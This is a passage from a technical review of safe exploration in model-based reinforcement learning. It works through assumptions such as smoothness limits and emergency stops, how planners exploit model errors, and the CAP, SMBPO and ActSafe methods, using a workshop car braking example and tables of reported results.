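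Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, looked for the least information that would be enough. They describe motion as $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ is the unknown drift and $g$ the effect of the controls, and they measure safety with a function $\phi(x)$ that is positive in safe states. At the edge of the safe region, safety changes at the rate

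$$\dot\phi=\nabla\phi\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big).$$

A single observation of $x$ does not determine $f$, so for every action there is a possible drift that would carry the system across the safety boundary. Ray and colleagues prove that this holds even when $g$ is known. An arbitrarily short history changes the result, because the system's current velocity reveals the combined effect of the drift and the last action. The computer can then push in a direction known to increase $\phi$. This requires knowing roughly how strongly the controls act and in which direction, for example that steering left turns a vehicle left.

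The theorem assumes very little prior knowledge, but it also requires controls that act directly on every state variable. Brakes change a car's speed directly but its position only through the speed, so the theorem does not cover the car in front of the wall. The correction may also require more force than the motors can supply, and Ray and colleagues leave engineers to allow for this when choosing a safety margin.

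*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that in an environment where destruction is possible, any agent certain to approach the best possible behaviour in the long run must eventually try everything, and so ends up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent that weighs the risks using a prior belief may instead stop exploring at some point, and therefore never find the best policy.

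### Small steps under known smoothness

Engineers can reject premise 4 by assuming that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose the car always starts braking 8 m from the wall, and the engineers know that its stopping distance grows by at most 2 m for each additional 1 m/s of speed. The stopping distance is zero at rest, so it is at most 8 m at 4 m/s, and a first trial at that speed is safe. If the car stops in 1.6 m in that trial, its stopping distance at 7.2 m/s is at most $1.6+2\times3.2=8$ m, so that speed is also safe.

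| Trial | Speed (m/s) | Measured stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 7.20 | 5.18 |
| 3 | 8.61 | 7.41 |
| 4 | 8.90 | 7.93 |

The speeds approach 8.94 m/s, the highest speed from which the car can stop in 8 m, and the car never hits the wall. Yang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. A machine can collect data only inside its feasible zone, and the zone can grow only if those data reduce the uncertainty outside it. In simulated control tasks, their algorithm expanded the zone without any violations. But they point out that exploration may end before the machine has reached everything that is safe. For example, if a dangerous region separates a safe region from the starting zone, the machine usually has to restart inside that safe region to explore it.

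The result depends on the limit of 2 m, which the trials cannot confirm. Between rest and 4 m/s, the stopping distance grew by only 0.4 m for each 1 m/s. A computer that took 0.4 as the limit would calculate that 20 m/s was safe, although the car needs 40 m to stop from that speed. Measurements can show that an assumed limit is too low, but not that it is high enough. Wendl and colleagues still assume that the constants describing how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change are known.

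It is better to derive the limit from physics. An engineer can calculate how fast the stopping distance may grow with speed from the top speed and the worst grip the tyres could have. Such a limit is safe but can be very cautious. If braking on ice might give a deceleration of only 1 m/s² and the top speed is 10 m/s, the limit rises to 10 m for each 1 m/s, and the first trial must not exceed 0.8 m/s.

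### A starting policy known to be safe

Smoothness determines how far a machine may move from a safe state, but it must still start from one. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) assumes an initial safe set, for which one known safe resting state is enough. *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data* (2020) assumes a control input that is safe at the first step. For the parked car, keeping the brakes on satisfies both assumptions.

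Methods with a cost budget need a whole policy beforehand. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that at least one policy has an expected cost of at most $d-\Delta$ under every dynamics function that the prior assumptions allow. With a budget of $d=1$ and a margin of $\Delta=0.2$, that policy's expected cost may not exceed 0.8 under the worst of these functions. Wendl and colleagues also assume that, from every state, the starting policy costs no more than the best safe policy. They need this because the starting policy takes over in the middle of a drive, and even the most cautious policy cannot prevent a crash if the learner hands over the car at 10 m/s, 8 m from a wall.

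An engineer can test a starting policy by running it, whether it comes from a simulator, recorded data or a hand-written program. Ruling out a crash probability above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 crash-free runs, which is realistic for a small car. But runs from the starting line don't show how the policy copes with a skid that the learner has begun, so the engineer would have to start tests from such states too. Even then, the tests cover only the real machine's dynamics, so they can't confirm that the policy is safe under every dynamics function the model treats as plausible.

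A human can also supply the safe policy one action at a time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that may ask a mentor what to do. The learner's score multiplies together its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because later successes do not undo a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

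Plaut and colleagues assume a form of smoothness, in which the mentor's advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. Even under this assumption and with a perfect mentor, in the worst case any learner either asks for advice constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when catastrophes are impossible, the learner can ask less and less often while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is a practical example of such a mentor, though the theory leaves out the time a human needs to react.

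### An emergency stop that always works

Wachi and colleagues assume an emergency action $\hat a$ with

$$P(s_1\mid s,\hat a)=1\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $s_1$ is the initial state. Whatever the machine is doing, the action returns it to the start with certainty. Their algorithm, called MASE, estimates the cost $\mu(s,a)$ of each action and an error bound $\Gamma(s,a)$. It permits only actions for which $\mu+\Gamma$ fits into the remaining budget, and triggers the stop when no action qualifies.

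Each stop brings a penalty, so the learner gradually avoids situations that lead to one. The penalty is inversely proportional to the smallest error bound among the available actions, so it is small early in learning, when the bounds are wide and many stops are unnecessary. If the error bounds are valid with probability $1-\delta$, the method satisfies its constraints with at least that probability. Even with the emergency stop, the method still needs an assumption such as smoothness to calculate valid error bounds for actions it has not tried.

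In the Safety Gym tests, MASE stayed within the safety limit in every episode, over five runs with different random seeds. Its final reward was lower than that of the algorithms that exceeded the limit. Wachi and colleagues suggest that frequent stops kept it from exploring. The tests took place in simulation, where resetting a robot is instantaneous and free.

The assumption that an emergency stop can immediately end an episode and reset the system is false for a moving vehicle. The car in front of the wall needs 10 m to stop, and braking does not return it to the starting line. Wendl and colleagues object that such an action can in effect stop time in any state. Yang and colleagues exclude it from their problem, so a learner cannot escape a violation by ending the episode just before it happens. Wachi and colleagues themselves say that human intervention may be too expensive in hazardous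 places, and that a machine there would have to learn to reset itself.

For a slow robot arm whose brakes hold it in place, a stop button comes close to what they assume, since a person can then move the arm back to its starting position. For other machines, an engineer can test a weaker assumption, that the machine comes to rest within $D$ metres from any speed up to $v$. The engineer must measure stopping distance at full speed, with the heaviest load and on the most slippery floor the machine will meet, and repeat the measurements as the brakes wear. These tests can be done in an open space, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's driver practises on snow away from anything to hit. The computer must then always keep more than $D$ metres clear ahead of the car. This weaker assumption does not help a quadrotor, but for a car it is easier to check than a smoothness limit or a policy's behaviour in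 every state.

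## Why planners select underestimated risks, and penalties that correct for it

A safe starting point covers only the first few trials. After that, the planner has to choose plans using a model that is still partly wrong. If it chose plans at random, an unbiased model would overestimate their risk about as often as it underestimated it. But the planner looks for plans with high reward and low predicted risk, and predicted risk can be low either because a plan is safe or because the model is wrong about it. The planner therefore tends to pick plans whose risks the model underestimates, a problem researchers call *model exploitation*.

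### A thousand dangerous plans

Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans for the workshop car, each with a true cost of 12. The limit is 10, so the car should carry out none of them. The model's errors are independent across plans and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2. A plan passes as safe if its error is below −2, which has a probability of 15.9%, so about 159 plans pass. The lowest of the 1,000 errors is typically about −6.5, so the plan that looks safest has a predicted cost of about 5.5. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead, a plan would pass only if its error were more than four standard deviations below zero, and the expected number of passing plans would be 0.03.

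A longer search also makes it more likely that a dangerous plan passes. With a standard deviation of 2, a single dangerous plan has a 16% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is 82%. An engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen plans would find no bias, because the bias comes from how the planner selects plans.

We can now add 100 safe plans, each with a true cost of 8. The table also shows the results when the planner uses a margin, accepting only plans whose predicted cost plus two standard deviations is at most 10.

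| Standard deviation of the error | Dangerous plans accepted | Safe plans accepted | Dangerous, with margin | Safe, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 159 | 84 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 100 | 0 | 98 |

With the less accurate model and no margin, almost two-thirds of the accepted plans are dangerous. If these plans are also faster, as plans that cut corners usually are, the planner will prefer them. The margin removes nearly all of the dangerous plans, but also most of the safe ones. With the more accurate model, it removes only two safe plans. It therefore makes sense to penalize each plan for its own uncertainty instead of lowering the limit for every plan.

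The example assumes independent errors. If a single unknown, such as the floor's grip, shifted all predictions equally, either all 1,000 dangerous plans would pass or none would, and a longer search would not raise the 16% chance. Real models fall between these two cases because similar plans share much of their error.

### Misranked policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's real expected return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

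$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

A planner that relies on the model then prefers the policy that is really worse. The paper proves that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order whenever its ranking differs from the true one, provided that the learner can vary its action probabilities freely within some range and neither ranking rates all policies as equal. The theorem therefore rules out a model whose only error is to rate some unequal policies as equal. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not remove such pairs. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions.

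Small reversals do little harm, so the paper also derives a horizon within which no reversal can exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$ under both the model and the true dynamics. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ may then be at most

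$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\tfrac12\Big[(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}\Big].$$

For $\varepsilon=1$, this gives 11 steps at $\delta=0.01$ and 101 steps at $\delta=0.0001$. A model a hundred times more accurate thus allows a horizon only about nine times as long. The theorem does not establish how often a planner picks a misranked policy, which can only be determined by experiment.

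### Longer searches that end in worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this on published world models that predict features of future camera images. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distance from the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After every repetition, they ran the current plan in the true simulator.

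In a task called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 planning repetitions, but in only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted cost kept falling. After 30 repetitions, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues also compared 50 candidate plans at different stages. After 10 repetitions, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. After 20, only 44% was, so by then the planner was choosing largely based on the model's errors.

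Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8%. On the Wall task, the predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Limiting actions to the range of the training data reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube.

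On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to an error in the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of each action, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. After further training on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%. With the data left uncorrected, a penalty on ensemble disagreement brought it to 61%. Checking whether the planned actions matched the movement in the predicted states brought it to 76%.

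When the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 repetitions, even the uncorrected planner reached 88%. That is reassuring for a task where a failed attempt does no harm, but a car that hits the block on its first attempt may not be able to try again.

Two other recent papers found little sign that planners exploit model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted returns of executed plans with the returns received. All its planners overestimated returns by about the same amount, roughly 2 at the shortest horizon and 2.5 at the longest. A constant overestimate does not change which plan looks best. But the planners all searched the same models, so the comparison shows only that none exploited them much more than the others. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual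 returns for a trained policy on one simulated task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step were the reason. Neither result concerns safety costs in the early phase, when the model's errors are largest.

### Charging a plan for the model's error

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAP, a correction for safety costs that starts from a limit on how far a policy's true cost can exceed its predicted cost.

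Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the true expected total cost of a policy and $\hat J_c(\pi)$ its predicted total cost, both discounted by $\gamma$. Let $d(s,a)$ be the total variation distance between the true and predicted next states after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\beta$ be the most that any policy can expect to pay from any state onwards. If costs are never negative, then

$$J_c(\pi)\ \le\ \hat J_c(\pi)+\gamma\beta\ \hat{\mathbb E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t d(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

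where $\hat{\mathbb E}_\pi$ is the average over rollouts in the model.

The bound can be proved by considering a drive whose first $k$ steps follow the model and whose remaining steps follow the true dynamics. With $k=0$ it is a real drive, and as $k$ grows it becomes a pure rollout. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ replaces one true transition with a predicted one, which changes the expected future cost by at most $\beta\,d(s_k,a_k)$, discounted by $\gamma^{k+1}$. Adding up these changes for all $k$ gives the bound. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version that allows other measures of distance.

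The bound is useful because the average on the right is over the model's own rollouts, so we don't need to know where the real car would go. If a penalty $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as $d(s,a)$ everywhere, the planner can replace the cost $c$ of each step with $c+\gamma\beta u$. Any policy whose penalized cost is within the limit will then also have a real cost within the limit, however long the planner searched.

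The remaining problem is to find such a penalty without knowing the true dynamics. In a system with a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, the computer can count its visits $n(s,a)$ to each pair of state and action and use

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

This is large enough for all pairs at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Replacing the 4 in the logarithm with $4K$ extends the guarantee to every policy in $K$ rounds of learning.

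### How much data the guarantee needs

For a grid of 64 squares with four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is $\sqrt{79.4/n}$.

| Visits to a state-action pair | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.82 |
| 80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so until a pair has been visited about 80 times, the penalty is no better than assuming the model is completely wrong. Visiting each of the 256 pairs 80 times takes 20,480 steps.

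Even a penalty of 1 is far too high for most budgets. Suppose the probability of a crash during a 20-step drive must be at most 5%, a crash counts as 1, and the model predicts no crash. Since $\beta$ is 1, the penalties along the route can add up to at most about 0.05, or 0.0025 per step. To meet that limit, the car would need about 13 million visits to every pair on the route. The count treats each square separately, so visits to one square provide no information about its neighbours. The braking trials needed only a few runs because the engineers assumed that similar speeds have similar stopping distances.

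At the start of learning, every count is zero, so the penalty is infinite and the planner cannot approve any plan. As noted earlier, data alone cannot show that an untried action is safe. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be too conservative for any policy to satisfy the constraint. Their algorithm collects its first data with a random policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

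### An adjustable weight

In practice, they replace the penalty with $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ and adjust the weight $\kappa$ after each round:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \kappa_t+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_t)-C)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the cost limit and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the weight changes. The next search is more cautious if the last policy's cost was above the limit, and less cautious if it was below.

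Ma and colleagues tested this in 100 randomly generated worlds of 8 by 8 squares, where the agent slipped in a random direction 20% of the time. Learning took 30 rounds of 500 steps each. The table gives the average number of rounds in which the policy exceeded the limit.

| Weight $\kappa$ | Return | Rounds over the limit, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.500 | 10.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 6.0 |
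| 0.05 | 0.468 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0 |

With the adaptive weight, no policy in any of the 100 worlds exceeded the limit, and the return was almost as high as without a penalty. They say this confirms their theorem, but the experiment did not use the theorem's penalty, which corresponds to a weight of about $8.9\,\gamma\beta$. A whole run has 15,000 steps, or only 59 visits per pair on average, so the theorem's penalty would have stayed above 1 for a typical pair throughout.

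The result is still impressive as an experiment, but the count of zero violations is hard to reconcile with the first round, unless the count leaves that round out. In that round, the adaptive version earned more than the best policy that respects the constraint, and according to the paper's appendix, the first policy may violate it.

### A speed limit and a skidding car

Counting visits is not possible on larger problems, so Ma and colleagues use the uncertainty of a neural network ensemble as the penalty and a version of the cross-entropy method as the planner. They tested CAP on two simulated tasks with 1,000-step episodes. The half-cheetah had to run at no more than half the average speed of an unrestricted expert. In Car-Racing, the input was an overhead image of the track, and the car was never supposed to skid. They compared CAP with two model-free methods for constrained problems,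 PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS.

| Task and method | Steps | Return | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 1.7 of 100 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 0 of 100 |
| HalfCheetah, FOCOPS | 100,000 | 456 | 0 of 100 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 108 of 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah, FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Car-Racing, CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 93.3 of 200 |
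| Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 101.3 of 200 |
| Car-Racing, FOCOPS | 200,000 | 16.2 | 172 of 200 |

After 100,000 steps on HalfCheetah, the model-free methods had no violations because their robots could not yet run fast enough to break the speed limit. Comparing methods at equal return is fairer. PPO-Lagrangian needed ten times as many steps to match CAP's return, and had 108 violating episodes along the way.

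On Car-Racing, CAP's car skidded in 93 of its 200 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian had about as many violations in total, but its car ended up standing still. A skid is much less serious than a crash, and a limit of zero is very strict, since a single skidding wheel counts as a violation. Still, with that many violations, CAP does not make the early phase safe.

### The weight rises too late

The adaptive weight $\kappa$ responds to costs the machine has already incurred. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per drive. Each crash raises $\kappa$ by $0.99\alpha$ and each drive without a crash lowers it by $0.01\alpha$, so 99 safe drives cancel out one crash. The weight can therefore settle only if about one drive in a hundred ends in a crash. This is acceptable if the requirement only limits average cost. But the weight falls with every drive until the first crash, so the increase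 comes too late if that crash destroys the car.

On HalfCheetah, the weight $\kappa$ started at 1. A robot that cannot yet run stays well below the speed limit, so the rule lowers $\kappa$ even though the model has learned nothing about running fast. On Car-Racing, $\kappa$ started at 0.1 and could rise only after a skid. The limit there is zero, and the cost can never fall below it, so the rule can never lower $\kappa$. According to the published settings, the updates use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam's steps are usually no larger than the learning rate, so with one update per episode, $\kappa$ would need about 90 skidding episodes to reach 1.

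Tests with fixed weights suggest that this delay was costly.

| Weight $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah return | Violations, of 100 | Car-Racing return | Violations, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93.3 |

A fixed weight of 1 led to fewer violations than the adaptive weight on both tasks, but also to lower returns. The main advantage of adapting $\kappa$ is that the engineer doesn't have to guess it. A guess of 0.1 would have led to 70 violations on HalfCheetah, and a guess of 10 would have kept the robot from learning to run. An engineer who cares most about the first few episodes could start with a high weight and let the rule reduce it only once the model has data from fast driving, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

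### Penalising noise instead of missing knowledge

CAP's penalty on HalfCheetah is the largest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicts. It doesn't include how much the networks disagree, which is the usual measure of uncertainty from lack of data. For the workshop car, this penalty could fail in two ways. On the windy strip, the networks correctly predict large random pushes, so the penalty stays high even after a thousand crossings. On the ice, where the car has never driven, the penalty is the noise level the networks extrapolate from the dry floor, which may be close to zero.

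CAP took this measure from *MOPO* (2020), a method that learns only from recorded data. *MOPO* uses the maximum over several networks to be more cautious. The measure is meant to cover both kinds of uncertainty, though the paper acknowledges that it may under- or overestimate the true error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that in noisy environments a network's predicted variance mixes noise with the model's own errors, while a cautious method should penalise only the errors.

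Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies inside learned models without any penalty and selected the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They then replayed these policies' rollouts step by step in the true simulator and measured how well each kind of penalty ranked the models' errors, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect.

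| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Noise and disagreement combined | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The predicted noise did almost as well as disagreement, so the objection matters less in practice here than one might expect. But these simulators are deterministic, so the spread a network predicts can come only from its own errors. This makes predicted noise a better measure than it would be in a system with real noise. The models also had large sets of recorded data, unlike a machine in its first minutes of learning. On the half-cheetah, all three measures were noticeably worse at ranking errors for exploitative policies than for recordings from other policies, where their correlations were about 0.8. Lu and colleagues conclude that this kind of error needs better penalties.

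CAP had far more violations on Car-Racing, where it uses disagreement, than on HalfCheetah. But the tasks and limits were also very different, so CAP's results don't cleanly test the effect of using disagreement.

### Making unavoidable violations unattractive

SMBPO, the short-horizon method of Thomas and colleagues, penalises unsafe states instead of uncertainty. An engineer specifies which states count as violations, such as those in which a robot has fallen over. Once a rollout reaches one, it stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. $C$ has to be large enough that no reward collected beforehand can make up for the penalty.

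Suppose an action makes a violation unavoidable within $H^*$ steps. At best, the machine earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on. A safe action lets it earn at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

$$\gamma^{H^*}\,(C+r_{\max})>r_{\max}-r_{\min}.$$

Apart from a common factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the left side is the reward the machine loses by receiving $-C$ instead of $r_{\max}$ after the violation, and the right side is the most reward it can give up by staying safe.

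With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the car that needs 15 steps to brake requires a penalty $C$ of only 0.17 per step, because the penalty continues forever. For the motor that overheats after 1,200 steps, $C$ has to exceed 170,000, because discounting makes such a late violation almost irrelevant.

This calculation assumes that the dynamics are known. With a learned model, Thomas and colleagues evaluate each action by the worst state in the model's set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true one, the resulting value $\underline Q(s,a)$ is never too high. They prove that the best-rated action in a state is safe, provided that some action there has

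$$\underline Q(s,a)\ \ge\ \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Far from the data, the set has to be large to be sure of containing the true outcome, so it may include a crash for every action. In that case the condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the condition to hold mainly in states the machine has already visited, so their guarantee, like CAP's, is weakest in the early phase.

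The program they tested is also less cautious than the theory. It uses the average over the ensemble instead of the worst case, because the worst case was too conservative and hindered exploration. Suppose four of five networks predict that a fast route past the block will succeed, with a value of 50, and the fifth predicts an immediate crash. With $C=0.17$, a crash has a value of $-0.17/0.01=-17$. The average is 36.6, so the program chooses the fast route over a slow, safe one with a value of 30. If it used the worst case, it would value the fast route at −17 and choose the slow one.

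The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics. An appendix sketches an extension to random dynamics, in which an action counts as safe if its risk of ever causing a violation is below $p$, and any riskier action leads to a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The paper notes that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, but for rewards between 0 and 1, the condition it derives requires $q\gamma^H>p$, which is then impossible. A single penalty cannot reliably separate an action with a risk just below $p$ from one with a risk just above it.

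### What the penalty achieved

In simulation, SMBPO had far fewer violations than the model-free methods, and its performance was similar or better. Thomas and colleagues ran each method five times per robot and plotted the violations without giving totals. Without the penalty, SMBPO is ordinary MBPO, which learned about as quickly but had more violations. Larger values of $C$ reduced violations substantially but slowed learning, much as larger values of $\kappa$ did in CAP.

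The two methods' violation counts aren't directly comparable, because exceeding a speed limit and falling over are different events, and a fall ends the episode. The methods also rest on different assumptions. SMBPO needs the violating states to be specified in advance, but its rollouts can then include a fall even if the robot has never fallen. CAP learns its cost function from experience, so it needs examples of skidding before it can predict a skid. SMBPO also assumes that violations follow soon after they become unavoidable, whereas CAP's bound covers distant costs but needs far more data. Both methods begin with random actions and do nothing to make them safe.

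SMBPO again achieved high returns with few violations on four robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), a later comparison by other researchers. The paper's own model-free method did better than SMBPO on two of the robots and slightly worse on the other two, where it needed more examples of unsafe states at the start. Model-free methods can therefore also reduce violations in these tasks, though a learned model seems to help when examples of failure are scarce.

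Caution can also prevent learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tested SafeDreamer, a world-model method designed to nearly eliminate safety violations. It had very few violations but earned much less reward. It learned nothing on two tasks with more complicated robots, although model-free methods learned both tasks. The paper proposes a competing method, so its tests may not show SafeDreamer at its best.

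*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) looks for a middle way between the average and the worst case. It uses the same kind of ensemble and short rollouts as SMBPO, but estimates a whole distribution for the worst violation that will follow an action. If this distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with negative values meaning safe, the policy has to satisfy

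$$\mu+z\sigma\le 0.$$

Suppose the model predicts that the car will clear the block by 30 cm, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 cm. At $z=1$ (84% confidence), the plan is acceptable because $-30+20=-10$, which is below zero. At $z=2$ (98% confidence), it is not, because $-30+40=10$. As the model improves, $\sigma$ shrinks and the same plan becomes acceptable at $z=2$. These percentages are correct only if the distribution is close to normal and the ensemble's spread matches its real errors. Even then, a plan can pass when a few plausible models predict a crash.

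## Requiring safety under every plausible model

A stricter rule is to reject a policy if even one plausible model puts its cost over the budget. Let $\mathcal F_n$ be the set of all dynamics functions within a calibrated model's error bounds after $n$ episodes. The machine may then run a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le d,$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the policy's expected total cost under $f$ and $d$ is the budget. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal F_n$, so the true cost cannot exceed this maximum. Like CAP's bound, this limit still holds after a long search, but the computer now has to find the worst model itself.

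Suppose the workshop car starts braking 1 m in front of the block. The engineers know from its records that the tyres can slow it by at least 2 m/s each second. They also know that no tyre on this floor can slow it by more than 8 m/s each second, so every value in between is plausible. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the car needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop, so under the worst model, $a = 2$, it may approach at no more than 2 m/s. If the true value is 8, it could safely approach at 4 m/s.

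### Finding the worst model

In the braking example, the worst model is the one with the least grip, but the worst model isn't always at an end of the range. Suppose the car turns left and the block stands ahead and to the left. With good grip the car turns inside the block, and with very poor grip it slides past on the outside. It hits the block only with middling grip, so a computer that checked only the two extremes would find both safe.

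Checking every plausible model quickly becomes impossible. If the floor has ten patches and each could have one of three levels of grip, there are 59,049 models. The cross-entropy planner of Tian and colleagues compared 9,000 action sequences. Testing that many sequences under every model would take about 531 million rollouts for a single decision. A Gaussian process allows infinitely many functions, so they cannot all be checked one by one.

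Control engineers often avoid the search by calculating, one step at a time, a region that must contain the next state whichever model is true. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* that this can be far too cautious, because the worst case can come from a different model at each step, although the real dynamics stay the same. Suppose the steering pulls the car to its own left or right by a constant but unknown amount of up to 1 cm per step. The car drives ten steps out, turns round and drives ten steps back. Under any single model, the drift on the way back cancels the drift on the way out. The step-by-step calculation also allows a pull to the left on the way out and to the right on the way back, which would put the car up to 20 cm off course.

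### Why caution alone can stall learning

At the permitted speed of 2 m/s, the car has to brake at exactly 2 m/s² to stop before the block. Each approach therefore confirms only that the tyres can supply 2 m/s², which was already the lowest plausible value. After a hundred approaches, the range of plausible grip is still 2 to 8 m/s², so the speed limit is still 2 m/s.

One hard stop from 1 m/s in the open would show how well the car brakes. The stop is safe under every plausible model, since the car would travel at most 25 cm. But it takes time and earns no reward, so a planner that maximises reward within the safe policies never chooses it.

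Optimism, the usual remedy in reinforcement learning, does not help here. An optimistic learner tries whatever could be best under some plausible model. The fast approach could well be best, but the safety rule forbids it, and the learner has no reason to try the hard stop. A safe learner therefore needs a reason to collect data that would show other policies to be safe, even when collecting those data brings no reward.

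### ActSafe

The algorithm in *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) spends a fixed number of episodes enlarging the set of policies it can show to be safe, and only then optimizes the reward.

1. The engineers supply a set $\mathcal S_0$ of policies that they know to be safe.
2. After each episode, the computer refits its Gaussian process and discards all models outside the new error bounds. A discarded model never returns.
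3. For each safe policy $\pi'$, it finds the highest expected cost $P_n(\pi')$ under the remaining models. It then adds any policy $\pi$ close enough to $\pi'$ that $P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$.
4. From the enlarged set, it runs the policy whose trajectory should pass through the most uncertain states and actions.
5. After $n^*$ episodes, it switches to the policy with the highest reward in the set.

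The term $D$ limits how much more the new policy can cost than the old one. If $a_t$ is the difference between their actions at step $t$,

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\min\{L_c a_t,\,2C_{\max}\}+T\,C_{\max}\min\{L_f a_t/\sigma,\,1\}\Big].$$

The first part is the change in the immediate cost, and the second is the change in all later costs, because a different action leads to a different next state. $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

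These steps can be very small. Suppose the budget is 1, the safe policy has a worst-case cost of 0.4, episodes last 20 steps with $C_{\max}=1$, the noise is 1 cm, and a full unit of steering moves the next position by 10 cm. If the new policy's steering differs by $a$ throughout, the second part of $D$ is $20\times20\times0.1a/0.01=4{,}000a$, and the first is negligible. The new policy qualifies only if $a$ is at most 0.00015. Changing the steering by 0.3 would then take 2,000 expansions if the worst-case cost stayed at 0.4.

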